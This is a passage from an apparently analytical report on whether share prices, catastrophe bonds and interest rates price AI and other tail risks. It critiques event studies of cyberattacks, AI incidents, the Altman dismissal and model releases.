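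| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dewan and Ali | 776 | 3 days around the news | −0.30% | −2.22 | None |
| Maréchal and colleagues | 126 | 3 days around the news | −0.84% | −2.58 | −1.23 |
| Ostertág and Stanek | 48 | 10 days after the filing | −4.40% | None | None |

Dewan and Ali's result barely passes the usual significance threshold of 1.96, and it fades over longer periods. Over 21 days, the average loss is 0.19%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The average fall of 4.4% after mandatory filings is less reliable than it looks, because one company in that sample lost nearly 62% on the eighth day for reasons not directly linked to its incident. That loss could account for about 1.3 percentage points of the average.

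### Why the correction changes the answer

The corrected test statistic in the second study has roughly this form:

t = A × √n / (s × √(1 + (n − 1) × r))

A is the average abnormal return, measured in units of each share's usual variability, and n is the number of companies. The other two terms correct the ordinary test, which assumes that shares are no more erratic around an attack than at other times (s = 1) and that different companies' abnormal returns are unrelated (r = 0). Both assumptions are doubtful. Some attacks turn out ruinous and others trivial, so returns vary more than usual when the news breaks. Many of the companies are in technology, so their shares tend to move together, and 48 of them provide less evidence than 48 unrelated companies would.

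The average correlation was only 0.012, but with 48 companies that was enough to shrink the statistic by a factor of √(1 + 47 × 0.012) = 1.25, from −2.58 to about −2.1. The extra scatter had a larger effect. The remaining reduction to −1.23 implies that returns were about 1.7 times as scattered around an attack as on ordinary days.

The correction changes only the uncertainty around the estimated loss, not the estimate. Very roughly, an average loss of 0.84% with a test statistic of −1.23 is compatible with anything from a 2.2% loss to a 0.5% gain. Dewan and Ali's figure of 0.30% lies well inside that range, so the two studies do not contradict each other. But Dewan and Ali report only ordinary test statistics, and their three-day result would no longer be significant if their margin of error were 13% larger.

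Maréchal and colleagues found one exception among the 11 types of incident they tested, data breaches, which cost companies an average of 1.3%, or $1.9 billion. This estimate is significant at the 10% level, where about one of the 11 types should appear significant by chance even if none had an effect. Still, they cite a 2003 study that also found significant losses only when attackers reached confidential data, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Their estimate of a 5.2% loss in healthcare is less reliable because it is not statistically significant on its own.

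### What investors seem to learn from an attack

The differences between companies are more informative than the average. In Dewan and Ali's sample, a company's first attack cost shareholders 0.79% over three days, while repeat attacks cost them 0.14%, which could be chance. Dewan and Ali suggest that investors had already priced in the risk at companies with a history of attacks. Companies with above-median scores for their data-privacy policies lost about 1.5 percentage points more than the rest. Investors seem to have valued these companies' reputation for security and marked down their shares when it proved undeserved.

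Losses also varied with company size. When prominent media covered the attack, smaller companies lost 0.79% and larger ones only 0.06%. This casts doubt on the study's headline figure of $309 million lost on the day of the news, which multiplies the average percentage fall by the average company value of $206 billion. A few very large companies dominate that average value, but large companies' shares barely moved. A frontier developer worth a trillion dollars would be among the large companies.

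A small market reaction may also be correct. Maréchal and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 12,000 cyber incidents in which the median cost to the company was $170,000, about the same as a typical annual IT security budget. Shareholders of a large company can ignore a loss of that size, even if the people whose data leaked lose much more.

Investors may also have priced in the risk before attacks happened. Florackis and colleagues (2023) measured companies' exposure to cyber risk from their regulatory filings and found that investors require a higher return to hold shares in the more exposed companies. This is consistent with weak reactions to attacks, because a share price that already reflects the risk of hacking has less far to fall. Maréchal and colleagues list three other studies that also find cyber risk priced to some extent, so the finding does not depend on one team's method.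 They also cite an earlier study by two of their own group, in which a 10% higher text-based score for cyber risk went with a 10% higher likelihood of an incident in the next year. Text can therefore contain information about exposure, although companies that write a lot about hacking may differ from others in ways that also affect returns.

Bond investors may even reward borrowers for fixing weaknesses after a cyberattack. In another study that Maréchal and colleagues describe, yields on American municipal bonds did not change in the month after an attack, but gradually fell over the next two years as the municipalities spent more on IT.

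### Natural catastrophes

Catastrophe bonds, which cover disasters such as hurricanes and earthquakes, are the most convincing example of investors pricing tail risks in advance. As Edesess explains in *Catastrophe Bonds*, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers) issues the bond, and the investors' money goes into safe securities such as US Treasuries. Investors receive the interest on those securities plus a regular premium. If a specified disaster happens before the bond matures, they lose some or all of their money, which goes to pay insurance claims.

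Suppose a bond pays a premium of 5% a year, and a computer model of storms and buildings puts the expected loss at 2%. The investor expects to earn 3% a year for bearing the risk. If the expected loss is really 5%, the investor earns nothing on average for bearing it. Because the price depends on the model's accuracy, investors need some way to check the model.

Tomunen (2021) compared actual losses with those the models had predicted and found them very close, though with large standard errors. The errors are large because losses are rare. For example, if 50 unrelated bonds each have a 2% chance of a total loss every year, investors should see about 10 losses in a decade, give or take three. Ten losses would be good evidence against a true chance of 4%, which would produce about 20, but would not rule out 2.5%, which would produce 12 or 13. In reality, the evidence is weaker because one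 hurricane can cause losses on several bonds at once.

The premiums exceed the modelled losses. The excess could be a risk premium, or it could mean that investors privately think the models are too optimistic. Tomunen takes the close match between predicted and actual losses as support for the first explanation. Either way, investors priced the disaster before it happened, and the price was roughly in line with the losses that followed.

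*Insuring the Uninsurable* (2022) explains that insurers treat pandemics, like war and terrorism, as uninsurable because the losses are likely to occur worldwide and all at once. A hurricane in Florida leaves most of an insurer's other customers able to pay their premiums, but a pandemic does not. The article proposes catastrophe bonds, since global capital markets can absorb far larger losses than insurers can. The bonds would help cover the losses, but investors would still have few past pandemics from which to estimate the probability of another.

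### The conditions for good pricing

Markets priced hidden tail risks best where disasters repeated, outsiders could measure each company's exposure, it was clear who would pay, and someone studied the risk for a living.

| Risk | Has the disaster repeated? | Can outsiders measure exposure? | Is it clear who pays? | Does research pay? | Was the risk in the price beforehand? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
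| Shuttle accident | No | Only through sales to NASA | Only once the cause is known | Barely | No sign of it |
| Crash in mortgage and credit markets | Rarely | Yes, but ratings omit the timing of losses | Yes | Yes, but many investors relied on ratings | Probably too little |
| Cyberattack | Often | Partly, from filings | Partly | Yes | To some extent |
| Hurricane or earthquake | Often | Yes, with physical models | Yes, by contract | Yes, for specialist funds | Yes |

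Four cases are too few to show which condition matters most, especially as hurricanes meet all of them. But the mortgage market shows that meeting most of them isn't enough. It had an industry of paid analysts and plenty of data on individual defaults, but little recent data on house prices falling everywhere at once, the event that mattered for senior tranches.

A safety failure can cost a company more in lost business than in payments to victims. Of the estimated $207 million that the Challenger disaster cost Thiokol, $150 million was forgone profit on a NASA contract it did not win, and $7 million went to the astronauts' families. The shares fell mainly because one large customer could take its business elsewhere. An AI developer that sells to big companies and governments faces a similar threat, as long as the customer finds out whose model was at fault. Investors may not be able to work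 out who is to blame within hours if a failure involves one company's model, another's software and a third's employees.

Traders had little to gain from researching Thiokol. A trader who knew about the seals and shorted 1% of the company, or $17 million of shares, would have made about $2 million from the disaster. If the chance of disaster was 1 in 25, the expected profit was $80,000 per launch before the cost of borrowing the shares. A trader could earn far more from similar knowledge about a trillion-dollar AI developer.

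AI developers' everyday failures, such as leaked data and agents that delete the wrong files, resemble cyberattacks in that they happen often enough for investors to learn what the next one is likely to cost. A catastrophe is more like a pandemic or a nationwide housing crash. If investors watch six developers for three years and see no catastrophe, they have 18 developer-years of evidence. At the usual 95% confidence level, they still can't rule out a 15% chance of catastrophe per developer per year, and the same evidence is consistent with a chance of one in a million.

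## Studies of share prices after AI failures

Researchers have begun to study share prices across groups of AI failures, as others have done for cyberattacks, but with much smaller samples. In *Are companies better off with AI?*, Song, Deng and Wang (2024) used an event study to examine 120 AI service failures at listed companies and found that the failures reduced the companies' value. Small companies lost more than large ones, and recent failures reduced value more than earlier ones.

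Song and colleagues also sorted the failures into four types. Share prices fell most after failures of accuracy, followed by safety, privacy and fairness. Investors might well react this way if they cared only about the company's own losses. A chatbot that gives wrong answers drives away paying customers, while a hiring tool that treats women unfairly mostly harms job applicants, who aren't the company's customers.

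But 120 failures is a small sample for ranking four types. If each type had 30 failures and a company's abnormal return typically varied by 3%, the average returns for two types would have to differ by about 1.5 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. The ranking is also based on failures of services in everyday use, so it is a poor guide to how investors would react if a frontier developer lost control of a model.

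### Five banks and a 21% loss

In *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024) studied five US banks and financial firms and found an average short-term cumulative abnormal return of −21.04% after AI incidents. This loss is far larger than the usual short-term loss after corporate scandals in general, which Méndez-Suárez, Simón-Moya and Muñoz-de Prat (2023) put at about 1% to 2% in their review of event studies, *Do current regulations prevent unethical AI practices?*

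With only five companies, one collapse can account for most of the average loss. If four lost 2% each and the fifth lost 97%, the average loss would be 21%. The estimate would be imprecise even without such an outlier. If the five returns had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval around a 21% average loss would run from a 52% loss to a 10% gain.

Companies whose shares fell after AI failures may also have been in trouble already. Durongkadej and colleagues found that financial firms with AI incidents had a higher bankruptcy risk and weaker operating cash flows than those without. The incidents could have caused both problems, but a struggling bank may spend too little on checking its software. Its shares can plunge in any week because of bad loans, whether or not it has an AI incident.

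The same study reports that the incidents lowered share prices across the wider financial industry by 0.13% over three days. An industry's shares can easily move that far relative to the market without any news, so five incidents are weak evidence that the damage spreads across the industry.

### Fines and biased algorithms

Méndez-Suárez and colleagues studied 31 fines of at least €450,000 that regulators imposed on listed companies between 2020 and 2022 under the GDPR, Europe's data protection law. They treated the fines as penalties for unethical AI. They added up abnormal returns from five days before each fine to five days after it, to allow for leaks and slow reactions. They concluded that some repeat offenders and their shareholders no longer react to fines and see them as a cost of doing business.

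The data don't support such a strong conclusion. Several of the fines had little to do with AI. The UK regulator fined British Airways, for instance, after hackers stole its customers' details. The study dates the largest fine, €746 million against Amazon, to February 2022, but Amazon had disclosed it on 30 July 2021. Even with the correct date, the fine's effect on the share price would be hard to isolate, because Amazon had published disappointing results the evening before. Its shares fell more than 7% on 30 July.

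Many of the fines were also too small for their effect on share prices to be detected. In the study's data, Meta's daily returns had a standard deviation of 3.4% before its €405 million fine in September 2022, which is equivalent to about 11% over 11 days. The fine was worth about 0.1% of the company. Removing the market's movements would reduce the standard deviation, but not enough to detect the effect of a fine that small.

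In an undergraduate thesis at the Wharton School, *The Ethics of Biased Artificial Intelligence*, Chinchankar (2022) examined the share prices of ten large US technology companies on the days when news broke that their AI was biased. She found no consistent abnormal returns, and so no evidence that market discipline prevents biased AI. This fits the finding that fairness failures cost shareholders least. But if such companies' abnormal returns vary by 1.5% a day, a study of ten events could not reliably detect an average loss of less than about 0.9%, or $9 billion at a trillion-dollar company.

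### Which failures get counted

Public databases of AI incidents would allow much larger samples. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined three of them and counted 9,001 incidents between 2016 and September 2026. They compared the incidents with companies' risk disclosures rather than share prices, but an event study using the databases would face the same gaps.

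Only 2,230 of the incidents involved a company that files reports with the US markets regulator. Allmendinger and colleagues could match 1,901 of these to filings from before and after the incident, and five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) accounted for 76% of the matches. Alphabet was the only reporting company with more incidents than OpenAI, which has no share price to study. Malicious use made up 43% of all incidents but only 8% of the matched ones, mainly because the records often didn't name the company behind the AI. An event study using these data would mostly measure how investors in a few giant companies react to faulty products.

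It would also be hard to establish when investors heard the news. The databases give the day the harm began for 1,036 of the matched incidents, but for the other 865 they give only the date under which they list the incident. The harm may begin years before the news, for example when a newspaper reports on a biased algorithm that has long been in use.

News coverage also influences which incidents get into the databases. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, one of the three databases finds its incidents in reports by international news outlets. Relying on news reports could exaggerate the average loss, because a fall in the share price is itself a reason to write a story. Suppose 10 failures out of 100 cost shareholders 5% and the other 90 cost them nothing. The true average loss is 0.5%. If journalists cover all 10 costly failures but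 only 10 of the others, the average in the database is 2.5%.

Event studies of AI failures leave out the failures that companies keep quiet. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) lists AI incidents in finance and reports that none of them appeared in four prominent databases. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the matched incidents in the data that Allmendinger and colleagues assembled. Event studies therefore test how investors price failures that have become public, and they can't show how many go undetected.

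### Bard, Gemini and the dismissal of Sam Altman

Three well-known episodes at large developers moved share prices by billions of dollars.

| Trading day | News | Share price | S&P 500 index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 February 2023 | Error in an advert for Google's chatbot Bard | Alphabet −7.7% | −1.1% |
| 17 November 2023 | OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman | Microsoft −1.7% | +0.1% |
| 20 November 2023 | Microsoft says it will hire Altman | Microsoft +2.1% | +0.7% |
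| 26 February 2024 | Controversy over Gemini's images of people | Alphabet −4.4% | −0.4% |

The Bard advert credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside our solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value on the day the mistake made the news. The mistake hurt nobody, and Google owed no one compensation. But Microsoft had demonstrated an AI version of its Bing search engine the day before, and Google's own AI presentation in Paris on the 8th disappointed many viewers. Investors were probably reacting to the threat to Google's search business, and the error was one small sign of that threat. The shares fell about another 4% the next day, although the error was already public.

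Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on Thursday 22 February 2024, after it had produced historically inaccurate pictures, including racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Alphabet's shares did not fall sharply until the following Monday, after a weekend of criticism. A one-day event study of the announcement would have missed that fall, while a study with a longer window would have captured it along with the effects of any other news about Alphabet. Investors were again probably worried about embarrassment and whether Google could compete, since the pictures posed little physical danger to anyone.

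The Altman episode looks more like a test of whether investors price safety risk, because it involved the leadership of a frontier developer. OpenAI's board announced his dismissal about half an hour before the stock market closed on a Friday, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest outside investor, fell 1.7%. Before trading resumed on Monday, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman, and its shares rose to a record close that day. Over the two days, they trailed the market by about half a percentage point. Altman's move to Microsoft should have worried investors if they feared he was careless about safety, but they seem to have cared more about which company would keep the talent.

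Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, instead treat the dismissal as a shock that made investors more aware of AI's dangers, and they look for its effect at companies outside the technology sector. They use a company's ESG rating, a score for environmental, social and governance practices, to measure how well it manages such dangers. Over three days, a company rated one standard deviation higher did 0.47 percentage points better, and the link was stronger among companies more exposed to AI.

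The pattern is suggestive, but the three days include both Altman's dismissal and Microsoft's offer to him, so the share price changes combine investors' alarm and relief. OpenAI's interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, also said that weekend that the board had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. Investors who believed him had no reason to treat the dismissal as a safety warning.

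### What happens to rivals

Competitors' share prices can help show what investors are worried about. After a failure, rivals' shares should rise if investors expect customers to switch to them, but fall if investors expect stricter rules, more lawsuits or public hostility towards AI in general. On the day of the Bard error, Microsoft fell 0.3% while the market fell 1.1%, which fits concern about competition slightly better than concern about danger.

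These effects on other companies, called spillovers, also distort event studies. Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen give Intel as an example in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026). In July 2020, Intel announced long delays to its next chips. Its shares fell and those of its rival AMD rose. A researcher who measures Intel's fall against an index of chipmakers that includes AMD will overstate it, because AMD's gain lifts the index.

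Suppose a developer's shares normally move one for one with an AI index, and they fall 5% after a safety failure. If a rival that makes up a quarter of the index gains 4%, the index rises by 1% and the developer's abnormal return is −6%. If the failure instead makes investors worry about the whole industry and the rival falls 4%, the abnormal return is only −4%. The method understates the loss when investors think other developers face the same risk. Leaving rivals out of the index would avoid this, but it is hard to find a suitable index that AI news doesn't affect.

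AI news now affects share prices well beyond those of direct rivals. Johannesson and colleagues recount that shares in the publishers Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell when Anthropic launched a tool for legal work in early February 2026. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examines a similar episode later that month and finds the sharpest falls among companies whose revenue the technology most directly threatened. In both cases, investors sold because the AI seemed to work. In the later episode, trading volume roughly doubled at the service vendors but also in the control group, which made those supposedly unaffected companies a doubtful benchmark.

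### Launches and safety laws

Using product launches to test whether markets price safety risk has the same problem, because launches reveal AI's abilities as well as its dangers. After the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Ceccarelli and Wang found that the fifth of companies with the lowest ESG ratings had an average abnormal return of −2.9% over about two weeks, while the highest-rated fifth gained about 1%. Yet Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024) found in *Generative AI and Firm Values* that a portfolio that bought companies whose workers' tasks were most exposed to generative AI, and shorted the least exposed, gained 0.44% a day over the same two weeks.

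Ceccarelli and Wang control for this exposure, so the upside of AI alone does not explain their result. A bigger worry is that other market news came out during the period they studied. On the day ChatGPT was released, the chair of the Federal Reserve hinted at smaller interest-rate rises and the S&P 500 jumped by 3.1%. Their window also covers new inflation figures and the Fed's December decision. They allow for each company's usual sensitivity to the market, and they find the largest losses among poorly rated companies with high AI exposure. Interest-rate news could explain this pattern only if it hit that group hardest. That is possible, but the requirement makes a purely economic explanation less likely.

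*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compares how companies' shares responded to model releases by five frontier developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. It uses the releases to identify which companies benefit when AI advances, and does not measure safety risk.

Shen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, studied how share prices responded to President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 on safe and trustworthy AI. Over the next ten trading days, shares in companies that talked most about AI on their conference calls lagged shares in those that talked least by 1.84%. The gap shrank when he left out large companies. Shen interprets the gap as the cost of regulation. If he is right, a share price can fall because the government is trying to make AI safer.

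Investors seem to have expected regulation in Europe to give some companies an advantage. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, studies the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for an AI Act. Companies with both a deep presence in the EU and fast AI hiring earned higher returns around the announcement, especially in high-risk uses of AI. The paper attributes this to their experience with European rules, which helps them cope with new ones, but a less experienced competitor's AI may be just as safe.

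Neither law is a good test of how investors view a frontier developer. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have been a better test because it targeted developers of the largest models. Nobody seems to have published an event study of it.

### OpenAI's investors and SpaceX

OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 and again in September. Investors could respond only through listed companies with a stake in OpenAI, such as Microsoft and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. No event study of either pause seems to exist, and any effect on Microsoft's share price would be hard to find. Suppose a company worth $3 trillion owns a quarter of OpenAI at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If a pause cut OpenAI's value by 5%, the company would lose about $16 billion, or 0.5% of its value.

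SoftBank is much smaller, so the same news should move its shares more. But it also controls the chip designer Arm, whose value rises and falls with the whole AI industry. Even a clear drop in either company's shares would be hard to interpret. Investors learn from a pause that something has gone wrong, that new products may be late, and that managers are willing to stop. The first two are bad for the price, while the third might reassure anyone worried about a catastrophe.

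There seems to be no published study of how SpaceX's shares respond to failures of Grok. One of the chatbot's best-known failures, a run of antisemitic posts in July 2025, happened when its developer, xAI, was still private. SpaceX's shares had fewer than 90 trading days of history until late October 2026, and news about rockets and satellites would still make the effect of Grok's failures hard to isolate.

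### When the price doesn't move

A share price that stays flat after a failure can mean that the failure cost the company nothing, or that investors had already allowed for it. Company disclosures studied by Allmendinger and colleagues support the first explanation for some harms. US companies must disclose risks that matter to investors. Their filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Few victims of disinformation can sue the company or stop being its customers, so the loss falls on them and not on the company. But the study has no data on costs, and some of the harms missing from the filings may still have cost companies money.

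The second explanation also has some support. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research by Jiang and colleagues, who found that share prices react less to incidents when the company had already disclosed the risk. Investors may have learned about the danger from the disclosure. However, companies that disclose more may be larger, and a failure of a given size moves a large company's shares less.

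Even investors who expect failures should value a share slightly less each time one happens, because they rarely know the day in advance. Suppose a $1 trillion developer has a failure every month that costs it $200 million. Each failure should lower its value by about 0.02%, which is too little for any event study to detect. But if one failure convinced investors that there would be two a month from now on, the extra $2.4 billion a year in costs would lower the developer's value by about $60 billion, or 6%, using the earlier 4% gap between required return and growth. A flat price after a routine failure therefore suggests that investors learned little about future failures, whether or not their expectations were right.

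## Tests of whether AI risk is built into returns and interest rates

Researchers use event studies to look for a fall in price on a particular day. A risk that investors already know about instead affects the average return a share earns over many years. Suppose investors expect two shares to be worth $110 each in a year. If they want a 5% return on the first and 10% on the second, which is riskier, they will pay about $105 for the first and $100 for the second. The extra five percentage points are a risk premium. Researchers can test for one by checking whether shares in companies exposed to a danger have higher average returns than other shares.

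Investors demand a premium only for risks they can't diversify away. Suppose 100 companies each have a 1% chance this year of a failure that halves their value, and an investor owns equal amounts of all 100. Her expected loss is 0.5% whether or not the failures are related. If they are unrelated, she will almost certainly lose 2% or less. If one cause would hit every company together, she has a 1% chance of losing half her investment, and she will want a higher expected return.

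In both cases the investor should pay about 0.5% less for each share to cover the expected loss. But that discount doesn't raise average returns, because losses from the failures offset it. A test based on average returns can therefore miss a danger specific to one developer, such as a leaky test environment, even if the market has priced it correctly. It can detect only dangers that many companies share, such as an AI disaster that leads to a crackdown on the whole industry.

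### A premium for news about AI policy

Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, looked for such a premium using a decade of The Wall Street Journal. The method runs as follows:

1. Take the 387,051 articles published from 2016 to 2025 and keep the 7,787 that contain both an AI term and a term for risk or uncertainty.
2. Run a topic model, a program that finds words that tend to appear together. It found 18 topics and treated each article as a mixture of them.
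3. Read the 20 most typical articles for each topic, and keep the topic if at least five of them discuss a harm from AI. Fourteen topics passed.
4. Compare each topic's vocabulary with the definitions in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that sorts AI risks into seven domains, and divide the topic among the domains it most resembles.
5. Add up each day's coverage of each domain and subtract the amount that the previous day's coverage would predict. The remainder is the day's surprise.
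6. Estimate each company's beta for each domain, meaning how far its shares tend to move when the coverage is surprisingly heavy. The estimates use the previous three, six or twelve months of daily returns.
7. Check whether companies with high betas earn higher returns in the following month.

The fourth step decided what the study could find, because three of the seven domains matched none of the topics.

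| Domain | Topics that contribute to it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misinformation | 1 | Premium of 0.49% to 0.57% a month |
| Privacy and security | 4 | No reliable premium |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 5 | No reliable premium |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 10 | No reliable premium |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 0 | Not tested |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 0 | Not tested |
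| Human–computer interaction | 0 | Not tested |

So the study covers misuse but not failures and loss of control, the other parts of safety risk. Shen had expected the system-safety domain to carry no premium, since most technical failures still affect only particular systems and their users. The newspaper did cover system safety, including one article in the sample about an AI pioneer's fear of human extinction. But the topic model grouped such articles into broader themes whose vocabulary was closer to that of other domains.

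The misinformation premium comes from two tests. In the portfolio test, Shen calculated the return from buying the fifth of companies with the highest misinformation betas and shorting the fifth with the lowest, each month from April 2017 to December 2025. After adjusting for standard influences on returns, such as company size, the gain was 0.49% to 0.57% a month, or roughly 6% to 7% a year. Without those adjustments it was 0.43% a month, which could easily be chance (test statistic 1.52). The result also depended on how Shen did the calculation. Of 75 versions, 24 gave a statistically significant gain, 14 of them only at the 10% level.

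The second test, called a Fama–MacBeth regression, uses all the companies, not only the extreme groups. Each month it fits a line relating the returns of about 3,700 companies to their betas at the end of the previous month, then averages the slopes over all the months. The results were much more consistent than in the first test. The misinformation slope was positive and significant in all 30 versions, while none of the 90 slopes for the other three domains was significant. The misinformation result also held under three other ways of measuring surprises and in a sample that ended before the release of ChatGPT. However, the 30 versions reuse most of the same data, so they are far from independent.

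Shen's "misinformation" factor is misleadingly named. It comes from a single topic, whose vocabulary concerns elections, government policy, AI regulation and online platforms. The mapping assigned 36% of that topic to misinformation and the rest to misuse and socioeconomic harm, so the misinformation factor is the daily coverage of AI politics multiplied by a constant. It peaked around events such as the passage of the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order and the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 international statement on AI safety.

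The direction of the premium also counts against reading it as a price for danger. If heavy coverage were a bad sign, shares that rose with it would work like insurance, and investors would accept lower returns on them. Instead, these shares earned higher returns. Shen argues that heavy coverage is good news because it means the rules for AI are becoming clearer, and that investors demand higher returns for holding companies that suffer when the rules are unclear. That is plausible, but Shen proposed this explanation after seeing the results. *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty* interpreted one of the same events, Biden's executive order, as a cost to AI companies.

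A more serious problem is that the betas hardly lasted. When Shen sorted the companies, the average betas of the top and bottom groups differed by 0.0915. In the following month, when the investor would have held the stocks and earned the premium, they differed by only 0.0044, about a twentieth as much. Some shrinkage is normal, because sorting on noisy estimates tends to put the companies with the largest errors in the top and bottom groups. But if the two groups reacted almost identically to AI news that month, it is hard to say what risk the extra 0.5% a month rewarded.

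### AI shares as insurance against AI

Investors who buy AI shares as a hedge against losing their jobs to AI might accept a poor average return on them, as they do on home insurance.

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this idea. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the specification and a preface, and AI agents generated the rest of the paper. The model includes a small chance each year of a singularity, a sudden leap in AI productivity. If one occurs, total consumption rises by 50%, but the typical investor's share of it halves, so she can consume 75% of what she could before (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75). With the model's risk aversion of 4, an extra dollar is then worth about 3.2 times as much to her, or (1/0.75)⁴. AI companies' share of all dividends jumps from 15% to 32%. Their dividends more than triple, while other companies' rise by a fifth.

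The model then calculates how much investors would pay for each dollar of a company's yearly dividends:

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes extinction | AI shares | Other shares | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0% | $10.40 | $9.80 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 0% | $15.50 | $11.10 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 0% | $26.50 | $13.30 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 20% | $20.50 | $12.00 | 1.7 |

AI share prices could rise even if investors came to believe that AI was both more powerful and more likely to kill them. Extinction risk on its own makes AI shares less valuable, because nobody would be alive to collect the dividends. But AI shares cost about twice as much in the bottom row, where investors see an extinction risk of 0.2% a year (20% of 1%), as in the top row, where they see none.

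The premium depends on ordinary investors being unable to buy the private stakes of founders and early backers. If they could, most of the premium would disappear, so new listings such as Anthropic's might reduce it.

Chen chose the numbers to illustrate a mechanism, and they don't measure how much of today's AI share prices comes from hedging. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, which fits the mechanism, but part of that difference came from growing profits. The preface also lists mistakes in the AI-generated text. One proposition, about when people would choose to block AI development, is wrong as written, but the price calculations don't rely on it.

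### Why danger should raise interest rates

Share prices are hard to interpret as a measure of catastrophic risk, partly because limited liability lets shareholders ignore most of the losses that fall on others. Extinction risk might instead affect government bond interest rates, because savers can't as easily ignore the prospect of their own deaths.

The relevant rate is the real interest rate, the rate after inflation. Consider someone deciding whether to spend a dollar now or lend it for a year at a real rate r. Next year's money is worth less to her for three reasons. She is impatient, which reduces its value by a yearly rate ρ (rho). There is a probability p that everyone will be dead. And if her consumption grows at a rate g, she will be richer next year, so an extra dollar will matter less to her. How much less depends on θ (theta), which measures how quickly people lose interest in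 extra money as they get richer. She is indifferent between spending and lending when

(1 + r) × (1 − p) = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^θ

For small values, this is approximately

r = ρ + p + θg

If the lending rate is below the rate given by the formula, people prefer to spend or borrow, and the lending rate has to rise until enough of them are willing to lend. With impatience of 1%, growth of 1% and θ = 1, the real rate is 2%. Adding an extinction risk of 1% a year raises it to 3%, but so would adding a percentage point of growth. A higher real rate therefore doesn't show by itself whether savers expect faster growth or a greater risk of extinction.

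Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this argument in January 2023 to claim that real interest rates were so low that markets were "decisively rejecting" the idea that transformative AI would arrive within ten years. Their fuller version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), defines transformative AI as technology that either raises world economic growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction. If savers were sure of 30% growth, the formula would give a real rate of 31%.

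They support the growth half of the argument with yields on inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real yields have tended to come before faster growth. For the extinction half, they rely on earlier research into how people save when they expect to die sooner. They prefer interest rates to share prices because AI would raise profits if it goes well but destroy them if it goes badly. Even rapid growth could lower share prices if the effect of higher interest rates outweighed that of higher profits.

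The claim that faster growth raises real interest rates has more exceptions than the claim that extinction risk raises them. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues themselves discuss a model in which growth brings a stream of new goods, so people always have something else they want to buy and never stop wanting extra money. Faster growth wouldn't raise the real rate in that model, or if people cared only about how their consumption compared with everyone else's. Extinction risk would raise the rate in both cases. Uncertainty lowers the rate, because people save more when they fear a bad future that they will survive.

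A rate of 31% also requires certainty. Suppose savers see a 10% chance that extra money will be worthless to them in ten years, because they will be either dead or extremely rich. They would pay 10% less for a ten-year bond, which would raise its yield by only about one percentage point. Even a substantial chance of such outcomes would therefore raise yields only modestly, and the usual movements in yields caused by economic news could easily hide the increase.

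### Bond yields around model releases

To separate AI from other influences, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studies how US government bond yields moved around AI releases. The latest revision, from July 2026, covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. Under the formula, real yields should rise around these dates if better AI makes people expect faster growth or greater danger.

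Bond yields fell rather than rose around AI model releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before a release, perhaps because outside testers already had the model, and lasted about six weeks after it. Yields on inflation-linked bonds followed the same pattern. The S&P 500 and shares of the chipmaker Nvidia didn't clearly react.

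Andrews and Farboodi tested whether this result could be due to chance by comparing the real release dates with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. Over a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, a result this strong would arise by chance 3.9% of the time, after correcting for testing many kinds of bond. Over 30 days on either side, it would arise by chance 13% of the time, which is not statistically significant.

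Splitting the releases by how forecasts changed on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict when general AI will arrive, made the result clearer. The predicted date moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around the first group, where the probability of a result this strong arising by chance was 0.7% over the shorter window and 4% over the longer one. Dropping any single release left the estimates similar. But 16 of the 30 release dates fell in 2025, when the windows overlap heavily, so it is hard to attribute a fall in yields to any one model.

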